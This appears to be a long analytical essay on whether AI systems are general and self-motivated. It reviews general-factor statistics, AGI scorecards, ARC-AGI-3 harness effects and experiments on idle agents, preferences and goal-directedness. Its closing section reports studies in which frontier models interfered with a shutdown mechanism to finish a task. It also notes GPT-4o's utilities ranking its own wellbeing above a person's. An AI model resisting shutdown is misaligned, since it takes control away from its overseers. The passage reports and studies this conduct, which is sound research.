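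Hanson expected superintelligences to have "vast and broad mental capacities" rather than stay narrow, although Munkittrick's summary of the dispute puts him on the same side as Knapp. He thought these capacities would come mainly from a huge stock of knowledge and a great deal of computing power. He was arguing against a sudden jump, in which one team finds a clever design and its machine overtakes the rest of the world within weeks. On Overcoming Bias, he also criticised Stross's essay as "strong on emotion, but weak on argument".

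In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson gave the example of large companies, which are more capable than any individual and can improve themselves, but only slowly. A supermarket chain can run warehouses, negotiate leases and forecast the demand for bananas because it employs different people for each task, so it has breadth without any general ability that a manager could increase.

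In Hanania's transcript, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson also said that nearly all useful computer systems were specialised tools. The podcast came out on 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4, and his remark was soon out of date. People now use the same language model to translate letters, write software and explain tax rules.

Hanson's explanation of where breadth would come from has held up better. Language models learn from an enormous store of human writing, the accumulated culture that he thought set people apart from chimpanzees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred small ways rather than a few big ones. But much of the improvement came from applying far more computing power to the same basic method, which improved many skills at once. Hanson was right to expect knowledge and hardware to matter a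 great deal, but he gave less reason to expect that one training procedure could turn them into so many abilities.

### Chess with a computer partner

Knapp (2011), in *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?*, discussed Stross's claim that human-level AI is unlikely. He argued that computers were better than people at chess tactics but hopeless at long-term strategy, so grandmasters could still beat them or draw. Similarly, he thought that Watson, the *Jeopardy!* champion, won mainly because it was faster on the buzzer, and that it got worse as the questions became more abstract. Kasparov's Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a computer during the game, seemed to confirm that people and machines have complementary talents.

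Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, describes how computer-assisted chess began. In 1998 he played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each had a PC running the chess program of his choice. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers the match ended 3–3. Neither player had to worry about tactical blunders, so Kasparov lost his advantage in calculation.

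In 2005 a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But the winners were two American amateurs using three computers at once. They knew how to make the machines analyze the right positions deeply, and they beat grandmasters who had more powerful equipment. Kasparov concluded that a good process mattered more than the strength of either the player or the machine.

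Part of Knapp's case was already out of date when he made it. Kasparov had written the year before that a $50 program on a home PC would crush most grandmasters, and a program as bad at strategy as Knapp described could not have done so. Partnership with a person was still useful in 2005, but chess programs have since become so much stronger that a person has little left to add. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use computers, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

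A human partner can become a burden as a program improves, because he has fewer of its mistakes to correct but just as many chances to make his own. Suppose the program finds the right move in 98 positions out of 100 and he overrules it in ten. Even if he corrects both of its mistakes, the team does better than the program alone only if he spoils at most one of the other eight moves.

Chess therefore doesn't support the idea that machines will always need people for strategy. It doesn't suggest that machines will become well-rounded either, because a program that no longer needs a human partner at chess still can't do anything else. Kasparov thinks it is a mistake to treat skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence.

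### How to compute a general factor

Yudkowsky's point about people who do well at many tasks refers to one of the oldest findings in psychology, the general factor. This is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. New Scientist (2011) recounts its history. Charles Spearman believed that one general factor, *g*, explained performance on all mental tests. Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven separate abilities, such as verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation. Each eventually conceded something to the other. In 1993 John B. Carroll reanalysed a large number of earlier studies and arranged abilities in three layers, with one general ability at the top and more specialised ones below.

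The calculation begins with correlations. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that each person's score on one exactly fixes their score on the other, with higher scores going together, and a correlation of 0 means that there is no such tendency. The researcher works out the correlation between every pair of tests, and then looks for the weighted total of all the tests that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. If there are *n* tests, all equally variable, and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation that this total captures is

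(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

With four tests and a correlation of 0.5, the share is (1 + 1.5) / 4, or 62.5%. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would be 25%, the same as one test's share. Statisticians call this total the first principal component. Factor analysis, a related method, separates out the variation specific to each test, and in this example it would attribute 50% of the variation to the common factor.

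A large general factor can appear even when no general ability exists, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916. Suppose that people have three independent skills, A, B and C, each equally variable. One test needs A and B, another needs B and C, and a third needs A and C, and a person's score on each test is the sum of the two skills it needs. Any two tests share one of their two skills, so their correlation is 0.5. The formula then gives (1 + 1) / 3, so a single dimension captures two-thirds of the variation, even though nobody in the example has any general ability.

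Hanson needed this for his reply to Yudkowsky, though it shows only that he could be right. Some common causes do seem to exist in real people. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, a reply to sceptics about general intelligence, lists several. Good childhood nutrition and low exposure to lead help all mental abilities. Practice at taking tests raises scores in every subject. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about 0.2, and the insulation around nerve fibres also seems to matter. Although these are several causes rather than one, a designer who could improve any of them would improve many skills together.

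### The general factor in language models

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac applied the method to AI in a 2024 paper in the journal *Intelligence*. They treated 591 language models like people sitting an intelligence test, using 12 tests of reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. They found a strong general factor, with models that did well on one test tending to do well on the others. Larger models scored higher on this factor, although each increase in size brought a smaller gain. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor measures intelligence or only achievement, as when years of tuition raise a pupil's marks in every subject.

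In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI did a similar analysis of more recent models, using their scores on a range of well-known benchmarks. One dimension again accounted for much of the variation, and Epoch interpreted it as general capability. A second dimension, which accounted for less of the variation, separated models that were good at acting as agents but weaker at mathematics and vision from models with the opposite profile. Epoch jokingly named this dimension "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models.

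Both findings count against the idea that AI systems are a random assortment of narrow talents. But the resources behind models vary far more than those behind people, and this variation alone can produce a general factor. Suppose mathematics and history are unrelated skills, and developers have made four small models and four large ones. The table gives every model's scores.

| Models | Mathematics | History |
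|---|---|---|
| Four small models | 20, 20, 30, 30 | 20, 30, 20, 30 |
| Four large models | 70, 70, 80, 80 | 70, 80, 70, 80 |

Mathematics and history scores are uncorrelated among the small models and among the large ones. But across all eight models, the correlation is about 0.96, and one dimension accounts for 98% of the variation, because developers spent more on the large models and made them better at both subjects. Real models also share much of their training text, and many are slightly altered copies of others, so the 591 models are not independent cases.

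These results are only tentative evidence about whether a language model has a single faculty of intelligence. They are more useful for predicting whether future systems will be broad, because a larger budget has raised many skills together, and developers can increase the budget without knowing why it works.

A general factor also describes how systems differ from one another, not whether any of them has a full range of abilities. If every model scored zero on a test of tying shoelaces, the scores wouldn't vary, so the test could not affect the factor. The analysis could therefore produce a strong general factor for a group of systems that all lacked the same ability. To find such gaps, we have to look at the scores on each test.

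### Uneven profiles

Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors tried to do this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used a theory of human abilities that descends partly from Carroll's work. They divided cognition into ten areas, collected tests for each, and made each area worth up to ten percentage points. GPT-4 scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

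| Area (maximum 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The table shows how things stood in 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, but it still illustrates both sides of the argument. Breadth improved in the two and a half years between the two models, with scores rising in seven of the ten areas, including vision and hearing, which have little to do with text. But GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination no healthy adult would have.

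The total can hide a gap like this. A system with full marks in nine areas and zero in the tenth would score 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%. If the zero is for long-term memory, the system is like a brilliant colleague with amnesia, but a reader might take the score to mean that it is nine-tenths of the way to matching a person at everything. Hendrycks and his co-authors give the same warning about their own score.

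Other methods would penalise the gap more. The geometric mean, for example, is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes the result zero. If the weak area scored 1 out of 10 instead, the geometric mean would be about 7.9 out of 10, or 79%, while the ordinary average would be 91%. The ordinary average suits a user who has many separate tasks and can do a few himself, while the geometric mean suits a job such as running a research laboratory, where one missing ability may stop the work. Like the choice of weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, the choice of method can decide which system counts as more intelligent.

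### Games without instructions

Another weakness of knowledge tests is that a model may have seen similar questions during training. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, designs tests that are easy for people but unfamiliar to AI systems. Its latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to try things to work out the rules and what counts as winning.

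When the foundation released the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading AI model, 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra got both scores on the same day. They differed because of the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. It got the higher score with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view.

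The gap of 37.2 points therefore does not show progress over time. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing models, and the 99.9% should not be compared with a rival's score on the standard harness. The 99.9% still indicates what Astra can do with suitable software around it, which matters because people who use a model as an agent always put some software around it. Neither figure shows whether the same software would help as much with other kinds of unfamiliar work.

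The rise from 0.50% in six months counts against the view that AI systems can only repeat what they have seen. The foundation doesn't release the games it uses for these scores to the public, so developers can't simply train a model on the answers. But once they knew what the test was like, they could give a model a lot of practice at similar games. That would make the model better at picking up the rules of small games, which is only one useful skill among many. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

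### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

In December 2025 LeCun repeated his view that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said people are highly specialised and seem general to themselves only because they can't imagine the problems beyond them. He cited chess as one example, since machines have shown how bad people are at it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that no finite system can be best at everything, but said the human brain can learn an enormous range of things. He found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, given what their brains had evolved to do.

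Hassabis also argued that, with enough time, memory and data, a system with the right architecture could in principle learn anything that a computer can compute, and that brains and today's large AI models come close to this. LeCun answered that doing something in principle is very different from doing it efficiently. Deep Blue, for example, examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person with a pencil, examining one position a second without sleeping, would need more than six years to match one second of its work.

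LeCun supported his view with a calculation about vision. The nerve from the eye to the brain has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible images. A simple visual task is a rule that answers yes or no to every image, so the number of possible tasks is

2<sup>(2<sup>1,000,000</sup>)</sup>

The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> connections. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, then 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits describe the whole brain, which can therefore carry out at most

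2<sup>(3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup>)</sup>

different rules. The exponent here has 16 digits, while the exponent for the possible tasks has more than 300,000. Human brains can therefore perform only a vanishingly small fraction of all visual tasks.

The calculation is sound, but nearly all the tasks it counts are worthless. A typical one is to say yes to a random half of all images, with no useful pattern. Failing at these is no more of a handicap than being unable to recite a random string of a trillion digits. LeCun is right that nobody is universally intelligent, but people are still general in the ordinary sense, as Hassabis said. LeCun himself said that much of the disagreement was about vocabulary. The ordinary sense is the relevant one for the 2011 dispute, because Knapp doubted whether machines would cover the range of things that people do.

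Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that developers should stop aiming for generality. They recommend systems that can learn to surpass people at any task that matters and to do useful tasks that people can't.

This proposal gives less support to the sceptics of 2011 than its title suggests. A system that could turn itself into a superhuman chemist in one week and a superhuman chip designer in the next would be extremely well-rounded, even though each result would be a specialist. Specialised modules could also cover all the stages of AI design between them, as the departments of a firm do, and an intelligence explosion would require no more breadth than that.

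### Learning a job and using a body

Most tests of breadth take minutes or hours, which is too short to measure the kind of learning a new employee does over months. An accountant who joins a small company learns things that weren't in her textbooks, such as which supplier always sends the wrong invoice, which figures the owner cares about and whom to ask when the records don't match. In his conversation with Hanania, Hanson made the related point that a machine that reasons very fast may still lack the specific knowledge it needs to do important things.

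When people learn on the job, their brains change. A language model's internal numbers normally stay the same between rounds of training, however long someone uses it. Developers partly make up for this by letting the model write notes and search old conversations. Notes work well for remembering facts, such as which supplier sends wrong invoices, but less well for acquiring a skill that depends on practice, such as playing the violin. A high average on short tests is therefore weak evidence that a system could learn an unfamiliar job over time, and so is a long time horizon measured on tasks that take hours.

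Physical skill is a separate ability, since a system could remember everything it had ever read and still be unable to carry a tray. Kasparov mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers tend to be strong where people are weak, and vice versa. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson suggests that AI researchers might claim to have solved the core of what an insect does, but he thinks much of an insect's intelligence lies in doing many small things reliably in a complicated environment. A fly has to land on a moving leaf, dodge a hand and find food in the wind, and an average of written test scores would not show whether a machine could do the same.

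A machine without a body could do most of the work of designing better AI, because that work is largely writing software and running experiments on computers. It could not build a chip factory or repair a power line, so it would need people or capable robots whenever further improvement required new hardware.

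## Controlled experiments on goals and initiative

A test score measures what a system can do when given a task. To find out whether the system is self-motivated, researchers have to watch what it does without a task, or give it one and look for signs that it is also pursuing another goal.

Initiative is hard to test in language models because they produce nothing until they receive some text. Even an experiment on acting without instructions has to start with a prompt, and that prompt may cause the behaviour the experimenters are looking for. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models took part in an imaginary vote that set individual interests against the group's. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions of the question 20 times, one stressing the risk to the individual and the other stressing cooperation. The models chose one of the options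 4.3% of the time when the wording stressed risk and 68.8% of the time when it stressed cooperation. Someone who saw the results for only one version could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about the models' goals.

A goal learned in training counts as self-motivation, so experimenters try to separate the effects of training from those of the prompt. They can give many models the same prompt, or one model many prompts. If a model behaves the same way however the prompt is worded, and other models behave differently, its training is probably the cause.

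Controlled experiments also have to distinguish goals from habits. Suppose someone turns left every morning to get to a café, and the café moves. If they want coffee, they will look for it elsewhere, but if they are acting out of habit, they will keep turning left.

### Paying an agent to be curious

Reinforcement learning researchers were building agents that explore without a task long before anyone tried it with language models. In some video games, a player scores nothing until he finds a key several rooms away, and an agent that presses buttons at random may never get there. So researchers gave agents a reward for curiosity, sometimes with no other reward.

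The agent has a second program that predicts what it will see next, and its reward is the size of the error:

reward = (observation − prediction)<sup>2</sup>

Suppose a lamp in a room is on, written as 1, and the program at first predicts 0. The first visit gives a reward of (1 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 1. If the program closes half of the remaining gap after each visit, the second visit gives 0.25 and the third 0.0625. The reward shrinks with each visit, so the agent looks for somewhere new.

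If the next room has a screen that shows 0 or 1 at random, the best prediction is always 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so every look at the screen gives a reward of 0.25, no matter how many times the agent has looked. By the third visit the lamp gives less reward than the screen, and the agent may stay in front of the screen forever. Boyden had imagined clever machines that end up watching videos forever, and this very simple one can do the same because of how its designers defined the reward. One remedy is to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error. Predictions of random noise can't improve, so the screen would then give no reward.

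A curious agent is self-motivated, since it explores without being asked. But its designers chose the reward, so the example supports the idea that people can build self-motivation into an AI. It gives no reason to think self-motivation comes with intelligence.

Curiosity rewards also apply to one action at a time. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that a language model can instead write itself a whole goal in plain words. In the paper's design, the agent reads the user's prompts and feedback but sets its own task.

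### Agents with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop without giving them a task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for a total of 18 runs. An agent could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally only replied. After each cycle, the software restarted the agent with the agent's last message as input.

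All 18 agents found something to do. In seven runs, they used the free time for a project. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, read up on how ants find food, invented an algorithm in which ants also leave a chemical warning, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, but found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the other seven runs, the agents philosophised about their own nature.

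The choice of model strongly affected which of these an agent did. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider had set most of the models to vary their wording very little from run to run, which may account for some of this consistency. It can't account for all of it, because Grok 4 had the lowest setting for variation and still did something different in each of its three runs.

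The instructions pushed the agents towards activity, though. They told each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and "must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that did nothing would have been disobeying, and it couldn't stop because the loop restarted it. The operator's replies also influenced the agents. He told the Gemini agent that its purpose was unguided exploration, and when he mentioned to a Claude agent that he was mortal, it began to write about how being finite gives life meaning. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which activities a model chooses than about whether it would start any without being told to.

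No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep itself running after the session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but the agents had only a notebook and a message box, so they had little opportunity to act to preserve themselves.

Some agents also reported feelings, such as a sense of accomplishment. Szeider had every model rate all 18 histories on a ten-point scale, from no experience to full human consciousness. One model could give a history a 1 and another a 9, so what a model writes about inner states is weak evidence of whether it has a motive.

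In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran a much larger experiment with weaker encouragement. They built four imaginary workplaces, including a city office that allocates part of a budget and a hospital that plans its wards. Each was a folder of documents containing work that plainly needed doing, such as a review awaiting a decision. Ten models worked in each workplace 15 times under each of four prompts, for 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps. Three of the prompts were open-ended, such as "Do what you want", and the fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

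| | Open-ended prompts | Request for a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent read the office's records | 96.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs in which it produced something or set itself a task | 18.7% | 86.0% |

In 80.3% of the open-ended runs, the agent ran out of steps or time without writing a file. It was rarely idle. Most agents reread the documents, and rereading took up over a quarter of all the steps in the experiment. The documents hadn't changed, so this looks more like a habit than a goal.

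In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction. It had no way to ask for one, so some of the inactivity came from an assistant's habit of waiting for a user's instructions. A fifth prompt, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", hardly helped. Among the nine models that took both tests, 17% of runs produced something with the open-ended prompts and 19% did with this one. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had substituted for an older model. It worked on one of the outstanding items in 87% of its runs, though in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the office's records.

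Results again varied far more between models than between open-ended prompts. Google's Gemma 3 12B produced nothing in any open-ended run, while Apertus 8B, a small open model, produced something in 90% of them. Apertus would rank first if we judged initiative by the amount of activity, but over half of its runs yielded only filler, such as a file that said hello.

Claude Sonnet 4, which took part in both experiments, kept itself busy in all three of Szeider's runs but produced something in only 32.2% of the 180 open-ended runs in the offices. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted, since Kozachek and Srivastava would have classed much of the philosophy in Szeider's runs as reflection, not production. Differences in the instructions and the loop probably explain another part. Most of the models in the offices were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current models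 may not be as idle.

The influence of the set-up is harder to rule out in longer experiments. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that talked to people and to each other on Discord, a chat service. The agents' unprompted messages eventually outnumbered their replies. But during the experiment the researchers removed instructions that discouraged autonomy, changed what information the agents received and began paying them a basic income of $15 a day to keep them going. It is therefore unclear whether the agents became more enterprising by themselves or because of these changes.

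### Coherent preferences

An idle agent could still have preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences in 23 language models by asking them to choose between pairs of outcomes. One of the researchers was Hendrycks, who expects competition to make AI selfish. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. For each pair, the model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

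They then looked for a set of numerical values, or utilities, that would reproduce the choices. A model's answers vary, so each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ<sup>2</sup>, which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>))

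where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, a pet snake has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1/√1 = 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The model should choose the parrot about 84 times in 100.

As models got larger, a set of utilities fit their choices steadily better. No set of utilities would fit arbitrary choices well. Large models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in two of the eight possible results, or 25% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the largest models.

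The models had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. The utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that an agent will protect its goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it does not show that models resist such changes.

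The restriction to two answers may have created some of this order. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended on the circumstances. When asked for their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A shopper who has to choose between two brands of salt will pick one, perhaps the same one every time, without caring which it is. Forced choices can therefore exaggerate how many definite views a model has, though they don't explain why those views fit together so well.

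A more serious doubt is whether the preferences affect what the models do. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that they do. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60% of the time. But these questions still ask about preferences, and a motive would affect what a model does even when the question is about something else.

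### Working for what one prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed an experiment to find out. They first repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. This first result confirmed the earlier work.

Then they told the same models that they were in a competition. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, or translated from Chinese. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for some outcome, such as saving a number of people of a particular nationality. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked highly and once for one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models picked the better of the two without knowing which outcome each was for.

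If the preferences were motives, the work done for the preferred outcome should have won more than half the time. Across 8,400 pairs it won 51.2% of the time, with an uncertainty range (48.7% to 53.6%) that includes 50%. Larger gaps in utility had no effect either. Essays written to save 1,000 lives were no better than essays written for a competition with nothing at stake.

The models were capable of better work. When the researchers kept the outcome the same but added a plea stressing the importance of doing well, the entry written with the plea won 76.8% of the time. An entry from a model told it was a "world-class" essayist, rather than a skilled one, won 61.2% of the time. Such encouragement thus had far more effect than the models' own apparent values.

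Another part of the experiment makes it less likely that the models just didn't believe in the sponsor. When the prize money would go to a plainly harmful cause, their work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no stated cause. This figure excludes cases in which a model refused. The models therefore took in what the prize was for and responded to it, at least when the cause was something their developers had probably trained them to avoid.

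Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences are not evidence of desires. That seems right for rankings of nationalities and animals, but the poor work models did for harmful causes points to a kind of self-motivation that Zhou and Ackerman give less attention to. The user asked for a good essay, and the model, without being told to, wrote a worse one because of a value that came from its training. Slama and colleagues, whose work Zhou and Ackerman discuss, also found that models' preferences affected their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

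### Effort on a given goal

If unfamiliar prizes don't motivate a model, a direct order might. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how much of its ability a model uses on a goal that someone gives it. They call this goal-directedness, and measure it with a fraction:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

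A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if its abilities are poor, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure them only with an unreliable ruler, but as often as it liked. For an 8 cm block the typical error was 0.8 cm, and averaging four measurements would have cut that to 0.4 cm. Suppose two blocks chosen at random make a 15 cm tower, the model could build a 17 cm tower if it measured as carefully as it can, and it actually builds a 16 cm tower. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

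The researchers had given each model the measuring as a separate task to find out how carefully it could measure. They did the same for the planning and building steps of harder tasks. In one of these, the model had to make two towers of equal height while the software occasionally changed the model's moves or interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

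Most models scored below 1. All of them took fewer measurements when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though it noted that it should probably take several measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable feature of a model. Their ranking also roughly matched how persistently most of them rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

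The prompt also had some effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

A high score would not have shown self-motivation, because the researchers supplied the goal. A low score is harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to be brief and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring could be pursuing its own goal instead of the user's, or it could be careless. To tell which, researchers would have to test whether the model makes an effort to be brief when brevity is difficult.

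The method also depends on estimating ability correctly, since an agent may fail a task because of a lack of skill that the separate steps didn't reveal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by changing the agent's surroundings without changing the difficulty, and by looking for information about the goal in the agent's internal numbers. The agent handled the changed surroundings well, but irrelevant things that looked like goals could still distract it.

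### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The picture of a superintelligence that relentlessly pursues one final goal assumes that capable machines are consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models become more consistent as they improve. They divided errors into two parts. Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average:

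error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose an office wants ten boxes of paper, and several AI agents each place the order twice.

| Agent | Boxes ordered | Bias<sup>2</sup> | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Erratic | 7, 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Older | 14, 16 | 25 | 1 | 26 | 4% |
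| Newer | 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The steady and erratic agents are equally wrong on this measure, but the steady one behaves as if it wanted 13 boxes, while the erratic one doesn't seem to want any particular number. An AI system with a firm goal of its own should make errors like the steady agent's.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about how an AI should behave, and the models usually attempted each one at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about equally accurate.

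Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were no more coherent, or somewhat less, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

There is good reason to be cautious about that forecast, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and it can rise without behaviour becoming more erratic. The older and newer agents in the table have the same variance. The newer one has higher incoherence only because it has lost most of its bias, and it would serve the office much better.

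An AI with a firm goal can also make scattered errors. A student who badly wants to pass an exam but doesn't know the answer to question 12 may guess differently each time she takes it, because she lacks knowledge rather than ambition. This may be why Mazeika and colleagues, who measured whether choices fit a single ranking, found larger models more coherent, while Hägele's team, who measured whether models repeat the same mistakes, often did not.

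The tasks had correct answers, and the researchers believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They accept that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve, which is the case that people who worry about misplaced goals have in mind.

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that consistently pursue a fixed goal are a tiny fraction of all possible systems of a language model's kind, so producing one should take a great deal of effort. But developers don't pick systems at random, and people have written many programs that play chess well, even though those are also a tiny fraction of all possible programs.

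Variance is also easier to reduce than bias. If an agent's errors vary independently, averaging four answers cuts the variance to a quarter, which the researchers confirmed with o4-mini. Averaging would lower the newer agent's error from 2 to 1.25 and its incoherence from 50% to 20%. They note that averaging rarely works for actions, because an agent can't send an email four times and average the results. It could still compare four drafts before sending one.

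### Why a model might resist shutdown

Of these experiments, the ones on self-preservation have attracted the most attention. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes over 100,000 trials in which thirteen models worked on a simple task in an environment that contained a shutdown mechanism. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the mechanism to finish the task.

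At least three explanations fit this result. The models may have wanted to survive, they may have wanted only to complete the task, like Russell's coffee robot, or they may have received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Similarly, a decorator whose client tells him to finish a room today and to let the caretaker lock up at six might wedge the door open at six to paint the last wall, even if he has no desire to stay in the building for its own sake. The explanations lead to different predictions.

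| Explanation | Would it resist with no task left to finish? | Would it resist once told that shutdown comes first? |
|---|---|---|
| It values its own continuation | Yes | Probably |
| It is determined to finish the task | No | Only if the determination is strong |
| It misread conflicting instructions | No | No |

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a follow-up study in an environment that Palisade Research had introduced. The researchers read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked and found that its resistance to shutdown was a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they changed the prompt to state explicitly that complying with a shutdown took priority over the task, the model stopped resisting.

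This is good evidence against a strong survival motive in that setting, because a model that valued its own existence above its instructions would have had the same reason to resist after the change. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* provides similar evidence. The models' behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was, and on where it was placed. Oddly, they obeyed it less often in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message, and a wish to survive would not explain that difference.

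The follow-up separates the other two explanations less clearly, because telling a model that shutdown comes first both removes an ambiguity and adds a new order. If the client tells the decorator that locking up matters more than painting, he may leave at six because he now understands what the client wants, or because the instruction outweighs his wish to finish. In the second case, he may wedge the door open again on the next job if the client forgets to repeat the instruction.

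The difference matters because people who use AI agents will often forget to include things in their instructions. But under either explanation, the model was pursuing a goal its user had given it, so its interference with the shutdown is evidence of independence, in the sense of acting outside its instructions, and not of self-motivation.

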